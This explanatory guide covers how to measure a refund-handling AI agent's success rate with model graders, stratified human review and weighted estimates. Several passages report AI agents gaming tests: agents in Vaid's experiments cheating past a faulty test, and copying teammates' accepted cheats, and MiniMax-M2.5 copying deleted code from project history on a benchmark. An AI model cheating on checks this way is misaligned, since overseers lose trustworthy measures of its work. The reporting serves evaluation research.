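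Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94–0.97, and those from MiniMax models 0.66–0.71. By Kohli's formula, three verdicts from the same model are worth 1.0 to 1.3 votes. In the earlier cost example with four grading notes per run, repeating every call three times raised the daily bill from $1,400 to $4,200, and most of the extra $2,800 would buy little new information.

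All these studies used short texts or simple choices. Graders' errors could be less correlated on long agent runs, because different graders may notice different things. They could also be more correlated, if the transcript is misleading. Nobody seems to have measured this for production agents.

### The case for panels

Kohli compares the panel with its best member, but a company can't know which grader is best until it has labels. The nine models in the main test were right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 percentage points below the panel. A panel therefore protects a company against choosing a bad grader.

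A panel can also outperform its best member, as one did in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling products for online shops. That panel combined 21 graders made from different models and prompts, though together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike in the studies above, model family made a clear difference, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

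Averaging several graders helps most when they give numeric scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a seven-point scale. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. Each model tended to rate too high or too low, and averaging cancels some of these errors.

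Pass/fail graders differ in leniency too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models check answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. On questions where a few graders dissented, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by passing wrong ones. Combining a strict grader with a lenient one makes the pass rate depend less on either supplier. Average accuracy in this test was 96.5%, but widely shared mistakes don't count against that figure, because the study treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the grader designs agreed on it.

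A second model may be most useful for finding faults rather than voting. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come partly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better alone than Claude reviewing its own work. The evidence is weak in places, since a program matched the findings to the planted errors and the 57% comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Still, the design is useful for grading because combining the reviewers' findings keeps faults that only one of them noticed, which a majority vote would discard.

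### A second model, a code check or a human label

If the answer is in a record, a code check is usually the best value. In the refund example, a second model grader caught 1,554 more failures a day. A program that reads the ledger would catch as many, at almost no cost, if just over half of the 3,000 failures that the first grader passes show up there. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, checking the database can't show where in the conversation the agent went wrong.

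Giving existing graders better evidence can also do more than adding graders. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number in half of a set of factual claims, then asked three small models whether each claim was true. Without sources, the majority accepted 43% of the altered claims, including 20% that all three models accepted. Checking only the claims on which the models disagreed would have missed that 20%. When the same models received a trusted source for each claim the majority had accepted, they accepted none of the altered ones.

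The task was easy because the altered numbers directly contradicted the sources. On scientific claims, larger models given the full abstracts still accepted 2 of 190 false claims, down from 44. The quality of the evidence also matters. When a basic search program chose the sources for the small models, they accepted few false scientific claims, but they also accepted only about 30% of the true ones, half as many as without sources.

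A second model is a better choice when the criterion requires judgment and no record contains the answer, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. It should be about as accurate as the first, and the company should test whether it catches failures the first misses. At the price assumed earlier, running it on all 100,000 cases would cost at least $350 a day. The same model can also be used for the second check if it receives something it didn't have the first time. *VeriHarness* (2026), on checking the results of long tasks, attributes the benefit of same-model checking partly to asking narrower questions and to looking up or recalculating specific facts.

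Human labels are a better use of money when the graders lack knowledge that only experienced staff have, or when nobody knows how often the graders fail together. Agreement among models doesn't show how often they fail together, even when it is nearly unanimous. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that a cheaper grading model had confidently got wrong, according to the reference labels. They repeated its answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. The models may share a blind spot, or some of the reference labels may be wrong, and only a person carefully rechecking the cases can tell which.

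To measure false agreement on its own work, the refund company needs failures found without the graders' help, because the rejected runs leave out every failure that both graders passed. If two graders each miss 30% of 200 confirmed failures, both will pass about 18 of them if their mistakes are independent and about 29 if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.26. Finding 200 failures by reading random runs would take about 2,000 reviews, or 167 hours at five minutes each. Planting errors in good runs, much as Zhou and Lin altered true claims, is faster, but the graders may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than the agent's own.

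## Choosing which runs people review

Under the staged plan for the refund agent, people review 500 runs a day, most of them cases that the other graders couldn't settle. Suppose the company sets aside 400 of these reviews each week, about 33 hours of work, for checking the system as a whole. The agent handles 700,000 cases a week, so these reviews cover one case in 1,750.

The company has people review runs to estimate how often the agent fails and to discover kinds of failure it doesn't know about yet. The estimate needs a sample that represents all the traffic. Such a sample is inefficient for discovery, because nine in ten of its runs are good and many of the rest show faults the developers have already seen.

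### What different samples contain

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the refund company sorts the runs into groups, or strata, and then draws at random within each one. It could sort them by the grader's verdict, which would give 619,500 passed runs and 80,500 rejected runs a week. The company could also review only the rejected runs, or only the runs on which two graders disagree.

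The table shows what 400 reviews would contain on average. The last row assumes a second grader that is as accurate as the first, with a correlation of 0.26 between their errors.

| Selection | Failures found | Failures that the first grader had passed | Success rate among the reviewed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 40 | 12 | 90% |
| Stratified, 296 passed and 104 rejected runs | 73 | 10 | 82% |
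| Rejected runs only | 243 | 0 | 39% |
| Runs on which two graders disagree | 132 | 66 | 67% |

Reviewers who read only rejected runs never see the 3,000 failures that the grader passes each day. They find six times as many failures as they would by random sampling, but the grader has already caught all of them. They also won't notice if the grader gets worse. Suppose its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. It then passes 5,000 failures a day, the pass rate on the dashboard rises from 88.5% to 90.5%, and rejected runs drop from 11,500 to 9,500 a day. These changes will look like an improvement in the agent to a company that reads only rejected runs.

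Disagreements are a much better place to look for the first grader's mistakes. But the company has to pay for a second grader on every case, and the reviewers still never see the 1,446 failures a day that both graders pass.

### Weighting each run by its chance of selection

Targeted samples give misleading rates unless the company corrects for how it chose the runs. Averaging the 400 verdicts from the stratified sample would give a success rate of 82%, eight points too low, because rejected runs make up 26% of the sample but only 11.5% of the traffic.

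The correction is to weight each reviewed run by the inverse of its chance of selection. Reviewers read 104 of the week's 80,500 rejected runs, so each one stands for 774 runs. They read 296 of the 619,500 passed runs, so each of those stands for 2,093. If they find 63 failures among the rejected runs and 10 among the passed ones, the estimated number of failures is:

63 × 774 + 10 × 2,093 = 69,692

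That is 10.0% of 700,000, which matches the true rate. Statisticians call the general formula the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (1/πᵢ)

Here N is the total number of runs, πᵢ is the chance that run i would be selected, and the sum covers the reviewed runs that failed. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an estimate is right on average for any choice of strata and any division of reviews among them, provided each stratum gets at least one random review. Weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of selection, so the company can't calculate a success rate from rejected runs alone.

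Pinterest has used this kind of weighting daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from a safety model, and a small constant in the formula gives even low-scoring posts some chance of selection. A language model labels the selected posts, and people check a random subsample. In three policy areas, adding the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

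Relying too heavily on the score to choose runs widens the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a violation with a low score then had a very small chance of selection and a very large weight if selected.

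The refund company would have the same problem if it spent 380 reviews on rejected runs and only 20 on passed ones. Each reviewed pass would represent about 31,000 passed runs. Half the time, the 20 would include no failures, and the company would report a success rate of about 93%. One failure among the 20 would lower the estimate to about 89%.

Pinterest monitors this risk with Kish's effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is the weight of each reviewed item. It equals the number of reviews if all the weights are the same. For the lopsided sample of 380 and 20 it is only 26, compared with 361 for the sample of 104 and 296. (The measure counts the loss from unequal weights but ignores the gain from stratification.)

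### How to divide the reviews

A stratum needs more reviews if it is large or if its outcomes vary a lot. If nearly all its runs have the same outcome, a few reviews are enough. Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, gives the division with the smallest sampling error:

reviews in stratum h ∝ Nₕ × Sₕ

Nₕ is the number of runs in the stratum and Sₕ is the standard deviation of their outcomes, which is √(p(1−p)) if a share p of them fail. Of the passed runs, 3.4% fail, so Sₕ is 0.181. Of the rejected runs, 61% fail, so Sₕ is 0.488. Multiplying Sₕ by each stratum's share of the traffic gives 0.885 × 0.181 = 0.160 for passed runs and 0.115 × 0.488 = 0.056 for rejected runs. Passed runs therefore get 74% of the 400 reviews, or 296, and rejected runs get the other 104.

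With Wₕ as the stratum's share of the traffic and nₕ as its number of reviews, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(Σ Wₕ² Sₕ² / nₕ)

| Design | Passed runs reviewed | Rejected runs reviewed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 354 | About 46 | ±2.9 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 354 | 46 | ±2.3 points |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 296 | 104 | ±2.1 points |
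| Stratified, with too much trust in the grader | 133 | 267 | ±2.8 points |

These margins hold only if the reviewers' verdicts are correct. Most of the gain comes from stratifying at all, because the share of rejected runs in the sample no longer varies by chance. Neyman allocation adds a little more, but it requires knowing how often passed runs fail. If the company wrongly believes that only 0.1% of them do, it moves most of its reviews to the rejected runs and loses nearly all of the gain (last row).

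In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same danger in real data. They took datasets that people had already labeled in full, including 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, hid the labels, and tested how closely different sampling rules could recover the full result from a quarter of the labels.

Sorting items into ten strata by a model grader's score and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error by 7–38% in eight comparisons on human preferences. Using the grader's confidence to divide the labels unequally was riskier. It helped with 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the effects ranged from 49.5% less error to 71.7% more. In the worst case, the grader gave one group of answers scores of almost 1, so the rule cut that group's quota from 25 labels to 5, although people accepted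 only 77% of those answers.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling. They also found that more complex estimators, which use the scores to adjust the human average, add little after stratification. Proportional sampling seems right for the refund company too, at least until it has measured how often its grader passes failed runs. In the example, it makes the estimate only 0.2 points less precise.

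The company might instead review a small pilot sample and divide the remaining reviews according to what it finds. But half the time, a pilot of 20 passed runs contains no failures, and a naive rule would assign no more reviews to passed runs. *TS-Neyman* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a stratum looks variable only by chance and gets too many reviews. Its algorithm repeatedly draws a plausible variance for each stratum and sends the next review where it would help most under that draw, so poorly understood strata keep getting some reviews. For all 19 systems in the tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, a simpler pilot-based rule did worse than a rule based on scores alone. The pilot-based rule's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75–91% of the time.

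Strata can be based on more than the grader's verdict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that varying the sampling rate between strata saves most when a model grader predicts human ratings well in some strata and badly in others. The refund grader may well be reliable on late deliveries and poor on disputed damage, in which case it would be useful to stratify by type of claim.

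### What active sampling saves

Active sampling, or active testing, uses a model's predictions to choose which items people label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) showed that the model used to choose items can be smaller than the one under test, which reduces the compute needed. But when Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted that approach from classification to free-form answers, it did no better than simple random sampling.

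Their own method has a cheap model answer every question ten times and sorts the questions into five strata by how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions with more varied answers get somewhat more labels. On four benchmarks, this matched the precision of simple random sampling with 15–28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). On MMLU-Redux, a corrected test of academic knowledge, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 under simple random sampling. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the method has not been tested on work where experts might disagree.

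Those savings are relative to simple random sampling, and stratified sampling is harder to improve on. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested an active method, RobustASI, on the 19 question-answering systems. It had less error than a version with uniform sampling for 18 systems, but less error than proportional stratified sampling for only 4. Another method, ASI, had less error than stratified sampling for 7.

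The two studies tested different amounts of unequal allocation, which may be why they seem to disagree about it. A constant in the formula used by Liu, Liu and colleagues keeps each stratum's sampling rate within about 1.7 times any other's. The rule that failed badly in the other study cut one group's quota to a fifth. Mild adjustments appear fairly safe, but large ones depend on the model's confidence being accurate.

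For the refund agent, proportional sampling by the grader's verdict would match the precision of 400 random reviews with about 250, or 37% fewer. That is a larger reduction than active sampling achieved on the benchmarks, probably because the grader has read the finished run, whereas the cheap model only attempts the question. The company already pays for these verdicts, so it should try stratifying by them before building anything more complicated.

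### Looking for new kinds of failure

Risk-based selection sends reviewers the runs most likely to have gone wrong. The warning signs can be simple, such as a large refund, repeated tool calls or an unusually long conversation, or they can come from a model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in text annotation by language models, describes two model-based methods. One selects the items on which the model reports the least confidence, which won't work with graders that almost always report high confidence, like those in MobileJudgeBench. The other trains a small program to predict the model's errors and samples items in proportion to their predicted risk, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in.

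Choosing some of the runs uniformly at random matters because a risk score favors the kinds of failure its designers already know about. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend including some random runs in every batch for the same reason.

Novelty-based selection picks out runs with unusual behavior, so no one has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that converts every step of every run into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar steps. A language model names each group after reading a few examples, so it doesn't have to read millions of steps. Reviewers can then look for problems that never trigger an error message, such as an agent exceeding its instructions or repeating a useless step in thousands of runs. Dar warns that agents' behavior can change until the old groups no longer fit.

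Comparing groups of runs can narrow the search further. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that summarizes each action without its task-specific details and highlights actions that are more common in one group than in the others. In a comparison of models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the tool highlighted a cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 copied the original code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed that history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

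A model grader might have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the same trick on a different benchmark, it called the action "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report of the problem.

In three tests, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order would have reached the first confirmed misbehavior after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. But these faults were fairly common, since even random order exposed them within a hundred actions on average. The method also needs a comparison group that doesn't share the fault. If the refund company compares this month's agent with last month's, it can find a new fault but not one that both versions have.

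Moving 100 of the 400 weekly reviews to this kind of search would widen the margin of error on the success rate from ±2.1 to ±2.4 points. That seems a small loss of precision for a chance to find new faults. The company should keep the search results out of the estimate, because it doesn't know how likely each run was to be selected.

### Faults that affect one run in 10,000

Suppose a fault sends one refund in 10,000 to a stranger's card, which affects ten customers a day. A random sample of 400 runs has a 4% chance (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰) of including at least one of these refunds. With a sample every week, the chance reaches 88% after a year, but by then the fault has affected about 3,650 customers.

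A clean sample also proves less than one might expect. If N random reviews turn up no case of a fault, the highest rate consistent with that result is:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/N)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. After 400 clean reviews, the bound is 0.75%, so the fault could still affect up to 750 refunds a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean reviews, or 75 weeks of reviewing, assuming reviewers recognize the fault when they see it. A bad run raises the number required. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, gives an example in which 45 clean runs show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If one run fails, it takes 77 runs to show the same thing.

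Reading runs at random is therefore a poor way to find a rare harm that the company can already describe. A program can search all 700,000 runs instead. Suppose it looks for refunds to a card that the customer added during the conversation, and finds 2,000 a week, including 63 of the 70 faulty ones. Reviewers who read 200 of these would find about six faulty runs, enough to learn what the fault looks like and write a check for it. But the company still wouldn't know how many faulty runs the search had missed.

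Even a low success rate per attempt can be dangerous if someone keeps trying. A fraudster with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The risk grows faster if each attempt builds on the last. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task that an agent can complete only by passing several milestones in order. In one example, the agent fails all ten test attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the bound holds for only 10 attempts. The second case is closer to what a refund company faces, because a fraudster who learns some of a customer's details in one conversation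 can use them in the next.

### When runs aren't independent

Drawing 400 runs one at a time can be inconvenient, and a company may prefer to read ten consecutive runs at each of 40 random times. But neighboring runs may share a cause of failure, such as a payment outage, so the tenth run adds less information than the first. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of the estimate:

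design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With ten runs per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 400 reviews are then worth about 211 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ±2.9 to ±4.1 points. (Kohli's formula for effective votes works the same way, with graders in place of runs.)

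Drawing runs individually at random avoids this problem if the company only wants that week's success rate. Predicting next week's rate is harder, because one change in policy or customers can affect thousands of runs at once. Dobi and colleagues make a similar point about weekly averages. If the errors in any two of the seven daily estimates have a correlation of 0.3, their formula implies that the variance of the average is 2.8 times what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated.

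Agents can also influence one another directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each main task included a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating to get past it. A script flagged suspected cheats. Language models that weren't told the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest.

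Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated if the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat didn't stop the copying. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat, even though an AI reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case.

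Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Problems that invite cheating could account for some of this difference, so the experiments that changed only the contents of the record are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating.

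It is uncertain how far this applies to refunds. All the tasks involved programming, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Within a single conversation, though, the effect carried over to a new problem. When the new problem had an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The gap shrank to 39% against 32% when Vaid gave the new problem to a different agent that had seen only its predecessor's notes on the first problem.

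Refund agents that handle each case separately can't copy one another in this way. But if they can consult a shared record of earlier cases, and one agent skips the eligibility check and passes, the others could learn from it to skip the check too. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group of such agents, a sample of 400 runs from just two groups would be worth only about 19 independent runs, so the company should spread its random reviews over as many groups as possible. Once reviewers confirm one such shortcut, they should next search the runs whose agents could see it in the record.

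## Getting human labels that can serve as the reference

The people who review the weekly sample make mistakes too. A reviewer who has five minutes to check a refund will sometimes misread an amount, and two experienced employees may disagree about whether a photo shows damage. Before the company measures its graders against human verdicts, it needs to know how often those verdicts are wrong and why.

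### How often people are wrong

Before discussion, pairs of annotators for Wang, Gu and colleagues' MobileJudgeBench agreed 88.4% of the time. Suppose every run has a right answer and each annotator errs with the same probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 88.4% then implies that each annotator is wrong on about 6% of runs. The real error rate could be higher, because two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

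Agreement can be far lower when there is no record to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four people reading each proposal. When two researchers both had a preference between two proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only the clear cases, which were pairs that one researcher, after a discussion, had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. On the final 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with that person an estimated 77% of the time. A more conventional estimate is 83%, but it covers only 50 of those pairs.

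Answers that experts write in advance can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in some of their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in all of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

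*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists traced the causes of 308 apparent model errors on six published benchmarks. They attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model. One question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and had to repair 29 and remove one.

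On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists checked only the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong. They would have missed a wrong reference answer that the model happened to match, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

### What label errors do to a grader's score

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random refund runs, of which 900 are good and 100 are failures. The model grader passes 95% of the good runs and rejects 70% of the failures, but the company doesn't know this and calculates both rates from the reviewers' labels. On average, it would get:

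| Reviewers' errors | Runs labeled as failures | Of these, runs the grader rejects | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 6% of runs, unrelated to the grader's errors | 148 | 68.5 | 0.46 |
| The same, after a second label and a correct ruling on each disagreement | 103 | 70 | 0.68 |
| 20 failures labeled as good, all of which the grader also passes | 80 | 70 | 0.88 |

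In the second row, the reviewers wrongly fail 54 good runs and wrongly pass 6 failures. The grader correctly passes most of the 54, but each of those verdicts is scored as an error. Even a perfect grader would appear to have a specificity of only 0.64 (94 / 148). There are so many good runs that a small reviewer error rate on them is enough to make up more than a third of the "failed" group. Apparent sensitivity stays at about 0.95 in every row.

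The last row shows the opposite distortion. The reviewers, like the grader, believed the payment tool's "success" message for 20 refunds that the company never paid. The calculation therefore leaves out those failures, which makes the grader look much better than it is.

Labeling every run a second time takes another 1,000 reviews, plus about 113 rulings where the two labels differ. Rechecking only the 126 or so runs on which the reviewer and the grader disagree would take less work. If the rechecks are always right, this gives an apparent specificity of 0.72 in the second case, which is close to the true value. But it doesn't help in the last case, because the reviewer and the grader agree on all 20 of the hidden failures. A company that rechecks disagreements should therefore also recheck a random sample of the agreements, and mix the two groups so that the person rechecking can't tell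 which runs were disagreements.

### Why reviewers disagree

Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. A refund reviewer might similarly read the order total as the price of the damaged item. An independent second reading is the best way to catch such mistakes, since the first reviewer has no reason to look again. A reviewer who makes many of them may need more time per run.

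A second reviewer won't help if both reviewers lack the same information. Two people who see only the transcript will both pass a refund that the payment tool queued but never paid. In 9% of the disagreements in the TASTE study, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in another 6% the proposal's wording confused both researchers. Reviewers should get the missing record and be able to answer "can't tell" until they have it.

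Other disagreements remain after everyone has read the same material carefully. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different facts to be true, such as how well a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. For refunds, the written policy probably settles more of these questions, but reasonable employees can still disagree about how much explanation a refused customer deserves.

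In such cases, it's better for the person responsible for the refund policy to make a ruling and add it to the criteria than to take a majority vote, which would produce a label without settling the question. If no one can settle a case, the company can mark it as disputed and calculate the success rate twice, counting disputed runs first as passes and then as failures. With 12 disputed runs in a random sample of 400, the two results would differ by three percentage points.

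*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a language model could clear up the ambiguous criteria instead. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the rubrics, and five models graded three datasets that already had human labels. Clarifying the rubrics without using those labels made the graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

### From first verdicts to a reference label

Reviewers need the written criteria and, for each criterion that requires judgment, a few worked cases near the line between pass and fail. One case might cover a customer who reports spoiled food but has no photo, where the written policy differs from what experienced employees do. The case should give the ruling ("pass if the agent refunds the food without a photo") and the reason, so that reviewers can apply the same reasoning to similar cases.

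The reviewer also needs to see what the agent did and what came of it:

- the customer's messages and photos
- the policy that applied on that day
- every tool call with its result
- the payment ledger and the customer's account as they stood after the run
- the agent's final reply.

The MobileJudgeBench annotators could replay a video of each run, step through the screenshots and read the agent's actions and reasoning. The reasoning can help explain an odd step, but it can also lead a reviewer to think a failed run succeeded. A refund reviewer should probably use the ledger and the policy to decide whether the outcome was right before reading the agent's account.

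Five minutes may be enough to label a short refund conversation but not a long run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task to label every step for OSWorld-Pro, the desktop benchmark. A company with runs that long should have people judge a limited number of subgoals and budget for labeling far fewer runs.

The software should show the grader's verdict only after the reviewer has submitted their own. A reviewer who sees "pass" first may accept it in a doubtful case. If the grader was wrong, the reviewer then repeats its mistake, and the grader's measured accuracy rises, as in the last row of the table. For the same reason, Husain and Shankar want people to annotate their first runs before a model suggests any problems.

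The OSWorld-Pro team also hid people's labels from one another. They first considered having a reviewer read an annotator's labels and comment on them, but reviewers were good at pointing out particular faults and struggled to give comprehensive feedback. So the team had each reviewer label the task from scratch, and software then highlighted the differences. Neither source measured how much an earlier verdict sways people, so the size of the effect on refund reviews is unknown.

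Wang, Zhang and colleagues also barred annotators from using language models and checked for signs of their use, such as repetitive patterns or unusual working times. A reviewer who asks a model for the answer defeats the purpose of hiding the grader's verdict.

Two people label each run separately, recording a reason and their confidence. How well they agree depends on the question. On OSWorld-Pro, Cohen's kappa between two independent sets of labels was 0.94 for whether a step had completed a subgoal, but 0.85 for whether the subgoal was feasible. Low agreement on a criterion suggests that it needs better wording or more worked examples.

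When two labelers disagree, they can compare reasons and revise their verdicts. The evidence that discussion helps is weaker than the TASTE study's summary suggests. Across all labels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% after. Agreement rose only for labels given with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on just 65 comparisons. Averaging the two labelers' original scores did no better than using one person's, so discussion may add something that averaging doesn't, but the samples are too small to be sure.

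Baig and colleagues were right to compare each label with those of people who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Two people who have just talked will agree more often, even if one has only given in to the other. To avoid that, a third person can adjudicate by reading the evidence and both sets of reasons and then ruling.

Husain and Shankar recommend letting one trusted expert decide what counts as good. This keeps the criteria consistent and avoids long committee meetings, but the expert's careless mistakes will go unnoticed if nobody else labels the same runs. The refund company could have its most experienced specialist write the worked cases and settle disagreements, while other specialists provide the first labels. Double labeling all 400 weekly reviews would raise the work from 33 to 67 hours, and the senior specialist would also have to settle about 45 disagreements if the specialists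 disagree as often as the MobileJudgeBench annotators did. If that is too much, the company can double label half as many runs.

**Keeping reviewers' disagreements.** The company should keep the first two labels alongside the final one. It needs them to estimate its reviewers' error rate and to see which criteria cause disagreement. It can also compare the grader's accuracy on runs where the reviewers agreed and runs where they disagreed. Dropping the runs where they disagreed would leave cleaner labels but easier cases. That may suit a benchmark like TASTE, which needs clear answers, but a refund agent also handles difficult cases.

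### Criteria that change during grading

People revise their criteria as they grade, which Shankar and colleagues (2024) named "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* Husain and Shankar's advice to read some runs before writing criteria reflects this. The study's tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria, writes several candidate graders, asks a person to grade some outputs, and selects the graders that best match the person's verdicts. Shankar and colleagues found that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this finding with a tool that derives scoring rules from examples, and criticizes several earlier tools for requiring users to state their criteria first.

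Because of drift, labels from the same week can follow different rules. Suppose a reviewer passes the first ten runs in which the agent hands a refund to an employee, then notices that these customers wait two days for an answer and starts failing similar runs. The labels are now inconsistent, even though the reviewer wasn't careless. The company can avoid most of this inconsistency by developing the criteria on one batch of runs and collecting reference labels on another. It should also record which version of the criteria each label follows, and relabel the affected runs if a criterion changes later.

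A later study tested whether people's judgments stay the same when the criteria are fixed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to each rate two sets of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers didn't know that one idea appeared in both sets. The reliability of the overall ratings was 0.59 (interval 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 would mean identical ratings.

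Despite its title, the study seems to show inconsistency more than drift, which makes it better evidence that one person's label on a matter of opinion is noisy. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance, and the researchers gave the criteria about the same weight both times. The study also couldn't show new criteria emerging, because everyone rated the same eight qualities throughout.

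The noise can mislead a team that tunes a grader to it. After the first round, Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted a model grader to match the researchers' ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. The chosen ideas appeared to improve, but the improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea. The refund company can run a similar check by adding a few old runs to each week's reviews without telling the reviewers. If verdicts on those runs change, part of any change in the success rate comes from the reviewers.

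### When a model may be the better reference

Labels from a hurried person with a transcript aren't necessarily more reliable than those from a strong model that can search the ledger, the policy and the courier's records. The physics problems in TheoPhysEval could take a specialist a day, and disagreements with a model exposed errors that the specialists had missed. In the study of support-case summaries, GPT-4o's judgments were also closer to an expert auditor's than the majority judgment of three annotators was. Lack of time also makes human labels worse. Baig and colleagues found agreement of around 50% in a side experiment with longer proposals and no discussion, and concluded that the reviewers needed more time.

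Models do worse on judgments they can't settle by looking something up. The best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people, and most other models were close to chance. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized completed subgoals almost as well as a person, but its F1 score for judging whether a subgoal was feasible was only 62, compared with 92 for people.

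For refunds, a model with tools could plausibly provide the reference labels for questions that can be answered from records, such as whether the courier had already reported the parcel as damaged. The model should quote the entry it relies on so that a person can check it in a minute. People should still decide whether an explanation was clear enough.

The model can also challenge human labels without replacing them. The reviewer decides first, the model then looks for evidence on both sides, and the reviewer may revise the verdict after checking that evidence. The model should examine every reviewed run, including those where the reviewer and grader agree. It also needs evidence that the grader didn't have, or it may repeat the grader's mistakes.

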